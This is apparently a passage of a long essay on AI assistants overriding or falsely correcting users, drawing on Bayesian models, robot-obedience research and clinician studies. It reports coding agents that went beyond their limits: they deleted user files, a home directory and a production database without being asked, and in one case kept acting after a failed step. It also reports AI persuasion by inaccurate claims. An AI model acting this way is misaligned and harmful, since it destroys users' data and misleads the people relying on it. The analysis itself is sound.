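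In one example, the walker takes a long route to a vegetarian café and passes a noodle shop, which is closed. The walker may have been avoiding a tempting donut store, or may just have chosen a bad route. They may also have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed, in which case they like the noodle shop a lot, even though they never ate there. If they knew it was closed, the program can't infer from the route whether they like noodles.

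Evans and his co-authors showed this route to 40 people and asked them to explain it. The program and the people agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, and both favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. This is good evidence that the program reasons as people do. It can't show that either is right, because the walker was invented and had no real preferences to check against.

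In this example, the program's record correctly lists the noodle shop as closed. If the record were out of date and the shop were open, the program would still correctly infer that someone heading there wants noodles, but it would wrongly infer that they are mistaken about the shop being open. An assistant that relied on the program might then try to help by sending them somewhere else.

Attributing false beliefs to users helps the method understand people who are mistaken, but can make it work less well for people who are right. Whenever a request conflicts with the assistant's own false belief, the assistant can explain the conflict by assuming that the user is mistaken.

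### The clinic that moved

Suppose a clinic has moved from Oak Street to Elm Street, but a driving assistant has an old map. A user who wants to go to the clinic says "Elm Street". The assistant considers two possible goals, the clinic and a shop on Elm Street.

By the old map, someone who wanted the clinic would say "Oak Street", so the assistant gives them only a 0.1 probability of saying "Elm Street" by mistake. It gives someone who wanted the shop a 0.9 probability of saying it. What it concludes then depends on how strongly it expected the clinic in the first place:

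| Prior for the clinic | Clinic: prior × 0.1 | Shop: prior × 0.9 | Posterior for the clinic | Where the assistant drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.180 | 0.31 | The shop on Elm Street |
| 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.68 | The clinic's old address on Oak Street |

With an up-to-date map, the assistant would consider a request for "Elm Street" about equally likely from someone going to either place. The request would then leave its prior unchanged, and it would drive to the clinic in both cases.

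In the first row, the assistant infers the wrong goal but drives to the right street, so the user can probably walk the rest of the way. In the second row, it infers the right goal but mistakenly decides that the user has the address wrong and overrides them, so the user ends up on the wrong street. The second row would still score higher on a test that only checked whether the assistant inferred the right goal.

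The switch comes at a prior of 0.9. An assistant that knows the user well, perhaps from a weekly appointment in their calendar, might have a prior above that. This extra knowledge makes it more likely to override a correct instruction.

The user can also make things worse by being clearer. If they say "the clinic on Elm Street", the assistant rules out the shop and can only conclude that the user has the address wrong. It will then drive to Oak Street with complete confidence. More information about the goal can't help, because the assistant is wrong about the location.

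The model does not include the possibility that the clinic has moved. Suppose the assistant allowed some chance of a move to Elm Street, and expected a user who knew of the move to say "Elm Street" with probability 0.9. With the prior of 0.95, Elm Street would become the better destination once the chance of a move exceeded one in nineteen, or about 5 percent. If that chance were 10 percent, Elm Street would be the right choice with probability of about 0.60.

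The result depends mainly on how the 5 percent chance that the clinic moved to that street compares with the 10 percent chance that a user would name the same street by mistake. Both figures are probably high, because each concerns one particular street. An assistant with a two-year-old map should take the possibility of a move more seriously than one whose map is from this morning.

If the assistant gives a move zero probability, no amount of evidence, including anything the user says, can change that, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and zero times anything is zero. A model that leaves out the truth in this way is called misspecified.

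### What a robot gains by disobeying

An assistant that simply drove to the street its user named would have avoided all of this. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out how much worse off such obedience leaves people who sometimes give bad orders.

In their supervision model, a person orders the robot to take an action, and the robot sees the order and the situation, then chooses its own action. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows what makes an outcome good. Each action has features, such as cost or speed, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The robot can see the features but has to learn the weights from the person's orders.

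The person orders good actions more often than bad ones, but not always. The chance of ordering an action is proportional to

exp(reward of the action ÷ β)

where β measures how error-prone the person is. If β is 2, an action worth two points more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be the one ordered. As β falls towards zero, the person stops making mistakes, and as it grows very large, the orders become random. Most of the analysis uses a simplified version in which one choice has no effect on the next.

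Milli and colleagues compare robots on two measures:

- obedience = the probability that the robot does what the person ordered
- autonomy advantage = average reward of what the robot does − average reward of what the person ordered

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, because it can only do better than its orders by disobeying some of them.

This example, which is not from the paper, shows how the two measures work. An assistant books hotels for a user who cares about price, distance from the station, and quiet.

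| Hotel | Price | Distance | Quiet | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 | 1 km | No | 6 |
| B | $80 | 2 km | Yes | 10 |
| C | $100 | 3 km | No | 2 |

The user asks for B eight times out of ten and mistakenly asks for A the other two times. An obedient assistant earns 9.2 on average. An assistant that has learned all three weights always books B and earns 10, so its autonomy advantage is 0.8 and its obedience is 80 percent.

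Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model never does worse on average than an obedient one. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the robot can calculate each action's expected reward from its average estimate of each weight, and it takes the action with the highest. The action the person ordered is one of those it compares, so the action it takes must have at least as high an expected reward. An optimal robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake.

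The robot eventually gains most from people who make many mistakes, because their orders leave more room for improvement. But it takes longer to learn what these people want, because their orders are weaker evidence of their goals.

The guarantee holds only on average. Even a robot with a perfect model will override some correct orders, but it gains enough in other cases to make up for them. The guarantee also requires the robot's probabilities to be correct, because it uses them to calculate its averages. If they are wrong, the action that looks best to the robot may be worse than the one the person ordered.

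### When the robot leaves out something the person cares about

Now suppose the hotel assistant tracks price and distance but not quiet. Hotel B is exactly halfway between A and C on both, so no weighting of price and distance can make B better than both of the others. The assistant will treat every request for B as a mistake, however often the user repeats it. It sees some requests for A and none for C, so it infers that the user prefers A and always books it. It earns 6, whereas following the user's requests would earn 9.2, so its autonomy advantage is −3.2.

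Milli and colleagues found the same thing in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that mattered. Robots missing some of these features were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but they still did better than a robot that always obeyed and eventually gained as much as possible. Giving a robot too many features is therefore much safer than giving it too few.

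This is because the number of features the robot tracks limits how many actions can be best. Given ten randomly generated actions and one feature, only the actions with the most and the least of that feature can be best, so the robot must regard an order for any of the other eight as a mistake. With nine or more features, each of the ten actions is best under some set of weights. Any order could then be correct, so the robot has less reason to disobey.

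These simulations used a robot that picks whichever weights make the orders so far most probable. After a single order, it obeys if any weights would make that order best, so it is at least as obedient at that point as any other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights. Misjudging how error-prone the person is also doesn't affect its choices, because a wrong value of β scales all the estimated weights equally and leaves the ranking of actions the same. The robot that would be best with a perfect model has neither of these advantages, and Milli and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer the simpler one.

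The simpler robot's behaviour on a first order can also reveal missing features. The robot always obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that had been the only order it had received. With the right features, it nearly always would. If the share of matches is clearly below 100 percent, the robot concludes that it is missing features and keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimates.

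If eight of the hotel user's first ten requests were for B and two were for A, only the two for A would match, so the assistant would keep doing what the user asked. In the simulations, robots with missing features did better with this test than without it, and robots with all the features did equally well either way.

The test detects only orders that no weights could explain, so a robot with ten actions and nine of the ten features would pass every time. This probably does little harm, because such a robot still accounts for most of what the person wants.

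All of this evidence comes from proofs and from simulated people whose mistakes follow a formula, which Milli and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real people. They advise building robots that can eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that err on the side of obedience for now. The off-switch game, an earlier model by three of the same researchers and a colleague, covers the narrower question of when a robot should let a person turn it off.

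### Being wrong about a fact instead of a preference

The robot in Milli and colleagues' model sees the world correctly but may be wrong about what the person cares about. By contrast, the driving assistant with a prior of 0.95 knows that its user wants the clinic but is wrong about where the clinic is. Some of the model's results still apply to this assistant.

The guarantee fails in the same way. Either kind of mistake distorts the robot's calculation of which action is best, so the action it chooses can turn out worse than following the order. The advice to include too much also applies here. Allowing for the possibility that the clinic has moved is much like adding a feature, because it gives the assistant another way to make sense of an instruction it would otherwise treat as the user's mistake.

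The ten-order test works less well for an old map. A missing feature affects many orders, but the map may be wrong about only one address, so ten ordinary trips would not reveal the error. Given what the assistant believes, a request for Elm Street is also unlikely but not impossible, so the assistant can explain it as a mistake by the user.

A similar test could count how often the assistant thinks its user has made a mistake. If it expects a mistake on one trip in ten but finds mistakes on five or more out of ten, the probability of that happening by chance is about one in 600, and the assistant should suspect that its map is wrong. But the test would still miss a single wrong address.

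The advice to err on the side of obedience is also harder to defend when the dispute is about a fact. People generally know what they care about better than a robot does, but they can easily have an old address. If the clinic had moved the other way, from Elm Street to Oak Street, and the user didn't know, an obedient assistant would send them to the old building on Elm Street.

### When a robot helps with the wrong task

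Experiments on assisted robot control show how wrong goal inferences hinder people. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012), eight students steered a robot by moving their own bodies to make it pick up an object from a table. The table always held two objects, and the robot tried to predict which one the student wanted and help them reach it.

At each moment the robot moved to

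(1 − α) × the position the user asked for + α × the position the robot predicted

The user had full control when α was 0, and the robot did when α was 1. α rose with the robot's confidence in its prediction, which grew as the user's movements got closer to the predicted object. A timid version of the robot gave more help as its confidence rose but never took over completely. An aggressive version took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold.

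In half of the tasks, the researchers told the robot which object the student was supposed to pick up. In the other half, the robot started by assuming that the student wanted the nearer object. The student always wanted the farther one, so the robot was wrong until the student had moved close enough to it. Each student tried both versions of the robot on easy and hard tasks.

The average task took about 28 seconds, and tasks took 30.1 seconds longer when the robot's prediction was wrong than when it was right. The timid version was faster on both easy and hard tasks when the prediction was wrong. When the prediction was right, the two versions took about the same time on easy tasks, but the aggressive version was faster for every student on hard tasks.

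The aggressive version took 19.4 seconds longer on average for a robot that is wrong half the time. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in less than 16 percent of cases. Together, these figures imply that aggressive help saved about 9 seconds when the robot was right and added about 48 when it was wrong.

These numbers are rough because there were only eight students. They also don't measure everything the students cared about. Some preferred the timid version on easy tasks even when it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements without realising that they weren't in charge. They were happy with the result, but only because the robot was heading where they wanted to go.

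When the aggressive robot headed for the wrong object, students quickly noticed and pushed the other way. This lowered the robot's confidence, and it went back to following them. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the user can always get the robot moving again by changing what they do, unless the robot is designed to oppose every movement they make.

The robot could correct its mistake because its model included two possible goals, one of which was right, and it treated the student's resistance as evidence for the right one. The driving assistant can't correct itself this way. When a passenger insists on "the clinic on Elm Street", it can treat that insistence as part of the mistake it thinks the passenger is making. Some later shared-control systems also handle cases where none of their known goals is right. If the user's movements fit none of those goals, the system returns full control to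 the user and learns the new goal from a few demonstrations.

Acting on a guess can also make it harder to find out that the guess was wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa tested two prediction methods on the recorded movements, and both did worse on recordings made with the aggressive robot, apparently because students moved less precisely when the robot was doing the work. The better method compared the user's whole path with the most direct path to each object, and it identified the right object for much more of the time than the other method did. But it failed in some artificial layouts because people don't take the shortest path it assumed, and some students, for example, moved one joint at a time.

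A later version of the work, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), concludes that the amount of help should depend on the robot's confidence in both itself and the user. This would protect users when the robot has low confidence in its guess, but less so when it is confident and wrong.

### Software agents that are wrong about their own work

A software agent can finish a task before its user notices a problem and has a chance to object. The agent also has to keep track of what it has done, and a false belief about that can be as damaging as outdated information about its environment.

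In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new folder inside it. The agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and suggested creating the new folder and then moving the files. Its command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed.

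According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the moves that followed overwrote all but one of the files. This probably happened because, on Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can instead rename the file, giving it the name meant for the folder. Each later file then gets the same name and replaces the one before it, until only the last is left. Attempts to undo the moves failed.

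Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, citing Mashable, reports that Gupta described himself as a "curious product manager" and not a developer. The story is based on his own report, though he also posted what he said was the full record of the session.

The agent understood what Gupta wanted and was trying to do it, so this wasn't an override. Each move would have been reasonable if the folder had been there. Listing the parent folder before the first move would have shown that the folder was missing.

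Such checks matter more in longer tasks. If each of fifty steps has a 2 percent chance of failing unnoticed, the chance that all fifty worked is only about 36 percent. An agent that assumes they all worked will probably be acting on at least one false belief by the end.

Telling an agent to leave something alone may not help if the agent can't recognise it. In September 2026, a developer asked an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the test environment contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to files stored elsewhere, in this case the developer's working files. When the agent cleared out the old test environment, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 of those files in less than two minutes, along with the roughly 7,300 it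 was supposed to delete.

The instruction was clear, and the agent may well have thought it was obeying. The damage also reached the files' stored history, so the developer couldn't recover them from there. This account comes from a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, so it is weaker evidence than Gupta's, which came with a record. Many commenters blamed the developer for not keeping a copy on another system. A copy would have limited the loss, but not having one doesn't affect whether the agent followed the instruction.

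Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a similar mix-up in August 2026, in which an agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

An agent can also combine a false belief with a goal its user never gave it. In April 2026, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, which provides software to rental businesses. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* says the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the real data. The backups were on the same volume, and the most recent backup stored elsewhere was months old.

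The company's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain what it had done. In the reply, reproduced in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. It added that Crane had never asked it to delete anything. Like the explanations for the 72 eggs, this reply is weak evidence of what went wrong. Business Today also describes the original task differently, as routine work on the company's infrastructure that included a command to "clean up unused resources". If that is right, the agent was carrying out a real instruction but misjudged which resources were unused.

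On either account, the false belief did so much harm because nothing stopped the agent from acting on it. The agent's access token was meant for a limited purpose but allowed almost any action, and the hosting company's interface deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The agent's instructions already prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Techzine concludes that rules in a prompt can't reliably control an agent, and that the restrictions have to be in the systems it uses. A confirmation step would have shown Crane the agent's mistaken guess before the volume was deleted.

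## What a false correction does to a user who was right

Researchers can measure the harm of false corrections by showing wrong advice to people who were right and counting how many give up their answer. They can divide that count by all the right answers, which shows how common the harm is, or only by the right answers that the advice contradicted, which shows how hard a false correction is to resist. The second figure is usually much higher.

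People's stated trust in the assistant is a poor guide to whether they will accept its wrong recommendations. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported trusting wrong recommendations less on average than right ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

### True headlines marked as false

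In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023, later published in *PNAS*), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested a representative sample of 2,159 Americans. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, some could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, and some saw fact-checks written by people.

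ChatGPT marked 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and was unsure about the other two. It marked only three of the 20 true headlines as true, marked four as false, and was unsure about the other thirteen. For anyone who believed one of the four true headlines marked as false, the label was a false correction. People who had to see the labels believed those four headlines 12.75 percentage points less often than people who saw no fact-checks.

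When ChatGPT had marked a true report as false, about thirteen fewer readers in every hundred believed it than in the comparison group. This is a net figure, because the experiment compared groups and didn't track whether individual readers changed their minds. It also rests on only four headlines.

ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, even though ChatGPT had identified 90 percent of the false ones. Fact-checks written by people added 18 percentage points to the gap between the share of true headlines that readers believed and the share of false ones, mostly because readers believed more of the true ones.

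ChatGPT 3.5 is now very old, and a current assistant with web search would probably mislabel fewer of these headlines, though newer assistants can still reject true news, as they did when they denied Maduro's capture. A better model makes fewer false corrections, but readers won't necessarily resist the remaining ones any better. Later studies of clinicians, some with much newer models, are more informative about this because many recorded each person's answer before and after the advice.

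### Doctors who had the right answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the physician saw the answer given by CORA, an assistant that searches medical texts and shows the passages it relied on. The physician judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Scaled down from 736 decisions to 100, the results were:

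| | Right after seeing CORA's answer | Wrong after seeing CORA's answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 68 | 3 | 71 |
| Wrong at first | 15 | 14 | 29 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

Accuracy rose by 12 points because 15 wrong answers became right and only three right ones became wrong. The average shows only the difference between the two. It would have risen just as much if 27 wrong answers had become right and 15 right ones had become wrong.

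The behaviour that does the most harm to people who are right can even produce a higher average. The published counts imply that CORA was right 87.5 percent of the time, so physicians who adopted all its answers would have beaten the 82.6 percent they achieved. But they would have given up all 48 of the right answers that CORA contradicted, rather than the 17 (35 percent) they gave up in the study. Whether the higher average would be worth the extra losses depends on how much weight one gives to a false correction.

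Physicians abandoned 23 right answers in all, including these 17. In the other six cases, CORA had agreed with the physician, who switched to a wrong answer anyway. The same thing happened more often in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, where clinicians used an image classifier to diagnose ear diseases. Of 46 right diagnoses that became wrong, 33 had matched the classifier's. Some right-to-wrong changes are therefore second thoughts or slips, and attributing all of them to the AI overstates the harm of false corrections.

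The table compares these two studies with another that counted changes in both directions.

| Study | Decisions | Wrong to right, per 100 | Right to wrong, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions, CORA | 736 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Brain scans, DeepSeek-R1 | 500 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| Ear diseases, image classifier | 1,300 | 29.5 | 3.5 |

In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, radiologists using the AI corrected 104 of 114 wrong diagnoses but changed 24 of 386 right ones, about 6 percent, to wrong ones.

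Judging by the counts in the ear study, the classifier contradicted a right diagnosis between 41 and 46 times, and the clinicians gave up 13 of those diagnoses, or roughly three in ten. This is close to the 35 percent in the CORA study, although that study used a language model rather than an image classifier. Each study had fewer than fifty such cases, so the true rates could be quite different. The 95 percent confidence interval in the CORA study runs from 22 to 49 percent.

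A randomised trial can separate the effect of wrong advice from people's own second thoughts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one from 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT-4o's recommendations available. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored an average of 14 percentage points lower than the other half, after adjustment. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. The researchers didn't record what the physicians thought before they saw the advice, so some of the loss may come from physicians who had no firm view.

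A comparison group also matters because hard cases mislead doctors and AI alike. In Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 13 family doctors spoke with simulated patients, sometimes with an AI assistant's suggestions on screen. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8 percent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 percent of the time if they couldn't. The 17-point difference wasn't statistically significant.

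Losing a correct diagnosis can be serious even when it happens rarely. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* reports on 920 reviews of head and neck tissue that pathologists did with AI help. In five of them, the pathologist missed a cancer that they had found when reviewing the same slide without AI.

### When a user gives up only part of a right answer

On questions with a numerical answer, a user can move towards the assistant's figure without adopting it. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

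(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 40 percent of the cells in a sample are cancerous, the AI's estimate is 60 percent, and the pathologist settles on 50. The pathologist has moved halfway toward the AI's estimate, so the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. If 40 percent was right, the final estimate is off by 10 percentage points, an error that a count of complete reversals would miss.

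Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts make such estimates for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's figure in view. Experts abandoned right assessments for wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7 percent, but smaller shifts toward the AI's figure were more widespread. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. An expert's estimate can drift over two weeks without any advice, so some of the 7 percent may have nothing to do with the AI.

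### Whether experience protects people

Experience usually helps users resist a wrong suggestion, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The drop was very large even for the experts, though frequent errors after a deliberately flawless start made this a harsh test.

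Smaller studies also find that wrong AI advice harms novices more. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback on X-ray images lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 among students. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared breast imaging trainees at two levels of training. The more advanced group had only about a tenth the odds of being swayed by a wrong AI estimate, but the study included so few trainees that the true difference could be much smaller.

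More experienced people may resist wrong advice partly because they resist advice in general. When the ear classifier disagreed with them, otology professors accepted its diagnosis 65.8 percent of the time, compared with 79.7 percent for junior residents. Clinicians who rejected the classifier's diagnosis were right only 31.7 percent of the time, so most of this resistance did harm. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* also found that examiners looking for early signs of cancer in the oesophagus reached wrong diagnoses in 16 percent of cases because they disregarded correct AI suggestions. The models that became better at resisting mistaken users had much the same problem, since they also became worse at learning from users who were right.

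### What makes a false correction convincing

A user who can't see a model's internal probabilities has to judge its answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. They showed people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

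The researchers also checked how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the model's own probabilities ranked the right answer higher about 75 to 78 percent of the time. People reading the explanations did so only 59 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but most of it didn't reach the reader.

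In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the model's explanations. People were more confident in an answer that began with "I am sure" than in one that began with "I am not sure", which is reasonable if the words reflect what the model knows. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A false correction followed by a paragraph of reasons may persuade more people than the same correction in a single sentence, even if the reasons are worthless.

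These participants judged an assistant's answers without first committing to their own, so the experiments can't show how many would have abandoned a true belief. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities, did measure people's views before and after a conversation. They asked people to rate their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, and then an AI or a human tried to persuade them by text. The AI moved their agreement 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to research them.

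Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's advantage. It wrote 294 words per message on average and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than debaters who had since been coached.

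The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be perfect) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that emphatic wording didn't account for the AI's advantage, since the AI used fewer intensifying words than the humans. This is consistent with the effect of "I am sure" in the other experiment, because a plain statement of how sure the assistant is gives the reader information about the answer, whereas intensifiers only make a claim sound stronger. The AI also hedged less than the humans, so it could sound certain without being emphatic.

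The persuasion experiments concern political attitudes, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. An assistant that corrects a date usually has no such instruction, and a person may hold on to a fact more firmly than to an opinion about policy. The effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. The effect of a false correction might fade too, but people have to make many decisions, such as a diagnosis, sooner than that.

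A false correction is even more convincing when its sources seem to support it. When CORA contradicted a physician's right answer and the physician judged that none of the passages it cited supported CORA's answer, only 2 of 25 answers changed. When the physician judged that at least one passage did, 15 of 23 changed. The passages were often on the right topic but didn't establish the answer. However, Chanda and colleagues didn't control how supportive the passages looked, and the physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found the passages convincing because they had already begun to change their minds.

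### Whether users can simply check

A careful user can sometimes easily check a correction before accepting it. Husk could count the letters in "seventeen", and the user who argued with Bing could look at a calendar. Users can also be sure of many things about their own lives without checking.

Other users ask the assistant because they can't judge the matter themselves. In multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who had read the model's answer chose the same one 82 percent of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

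Professionals have more ways to check an AI's answer, but they don't always use them. The physicians in Pakistan had twenty hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could consult conventional medical resources. They had 75 minutes for six cases, about twelve minutes each. The planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points. They could have looked up any diagnosis they doubted, but a fluent and plausible recommendation gives a reader little reason to doubt it.

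Checking the assistant's own sources may not be enough either. The physicians who used CORA had to read and judge every passage before giving a final answer, which is more checking than most users do. Most of the wrong answers they accepted had seemed to pass this check. An independent source would be a better test, because the assistant didn't select it to go with its answer.

Even direct evidence may not convince a user that the AI is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI system that wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who were highly sensitive to a treatment and those who weren't. The physicians treated a series of these patients and saw results in which both groups responded equally well, but they still struggled to learn that the classification was wrong.

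Checking also takes time, mostly on corrections that turn out to be right. Suppose that 19 of an assistant's 20 corrections are right and that each takes five minutes to check. A user who checks them all will spend 100 minutes to catch one false correction. That is well worth it for a drug dose but not for a film's release date. If a check takes an hour or needs a specialist, few people will do it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

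An assistant can reduce the harm from its false corrections by showing which corrections most need checking. When Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers didn't improve, because they seldom knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A user who was right already has the better answer, so an honest "I'm not sure" might be enough for them to keep it.

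## How much a disagreement should lower the assistant's confidence

An assistant that says "I'm not sure" when it is unsure may help a user keep a correct answer, but one that said it after every objection would be no use to users who are wrong. How much a disagreement should lower the assistant's confidence depends on how often it and the user are each right about that kind of question.

Take a question with two possible answers. Let a be the probability that the assistant gets it right, and h the probability that the user does. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely, then

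P(assistant right | they disagree) = a(1−h) / [a(1−h) + h(1−a)]

The numerator is the probability that the assistant is right and the user wrong, and the denominator adds the probability that the user is right and the assistant wrong. If the assistant is right 95 percent of the time and the user 70 percent, the chance that the assistant is right when they disagree is 0.285 ÷ 0.32, or 0.89. If the user is right 99 percent of the time, it is 0.0095 ÷ 0.059, or 0.16. The table gives this chance for other pairs of accuracy rates.

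| User's accuracy | Assistant's accuracy 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 70% | 63% | 89% | 98% |
| 90% | 31% | 68% | 92% |
| 95% | 17% | 50% | 84% |
| 99% | 4% | 16% | 50% |

Suppose the 95 percent assistant and the 99 percent user answer 10,000 such questions. Both are right on 9,405 and both are wrong on 5. They disagree on the other 590, and the assistant is right on only 95 of those. If it corrects the user every time they disagree, 84 percent of its corrections will be false. Yet if it claims 95 percent confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, because it is right on 9,500 of the 10,000. Calibration over all questions therefore doesn't measure how many of an assistant's corrections are true.

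The assistant can do better if its confidence reflects its chance of being right about each particular question. If it is rightly 99.9 percent sure of an answer and a user who is right 99 percent of the time disagrees, it still has a 91 percent chance of being right.

When a question has more than two possible answers, both sides of a dispute can be wrong. Two parties who are each right 60 percent of the time, and who never give the same wrong answer, will each be right in 37.5 percent of their disputes, and neither will be right in the remaining 25 percent. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, neither side was right in about 28 percent of the disputes.

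When an assistant and its user share more errors than chance would produce, the more accurate of the two is more likely to be right when they disagree. If the assistant is 95 percent accurate on two-answer questions, the user is 70 percent accurate and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1.5 percent of questions, and the assistant is right in 89 percent of their disagreements. If both are wrong on 4 percent of questions instead, the assistant is right in 96 percent. Against a user who is 99 percent accurate, the assistant's chance of being right falls from 16 to 10 percent if both are wrong on 0.5 percent of questions. Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring, since both may have picked up the same popular myth.

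Users choose when to object. Someone who is right about a subject 70 percent of the time may keep quiet when unsure and speak up only about the parts they know. So h should be how often a user is right when they object, which may be well above their general accuracy.

### What users know best and what they often get wrong

A person's reliability can vary greatly from one subject to another, so no single value of h fits every disagreement. People usually know where they are, what is on the screen in front of them, and whether they have just run a mile. They know how their own workplace does things, including its unwritten habits. They are close to being the final authority on their own wishes. They may misjudge what they will enjoy, but an assistant usually has little evidence to contradict them.

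Recent events are different because the main change is in a, the chance that the assistant's stored answer is right. If a user who half-remembers a headline is right only 70 percent of the time, and the assistant's stored answer is out of date half the time, the assistant has a 30 percent chance of being right when they disagree.

Users are less reliable about causes and about anything they know only from hearsay or distant memory. A person with chest pain can report the pain far better than they can diagnose it. People also misremember dates, make mistakes in mental arithmetic, repeat common misconceptions and assume the law they grew up with applies abroad.

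Many messages mix the two kinds of claim. Someone who writes "the update broke my printer" is almost certainly right that the printer has stopped working but may well be wrong about the cause. An assistant that assigns one value of h to the whole sentence will either doubt that the printer has stopped working or accept the user's explanation too easily.

### Estimating a user's accuracy without prejudice

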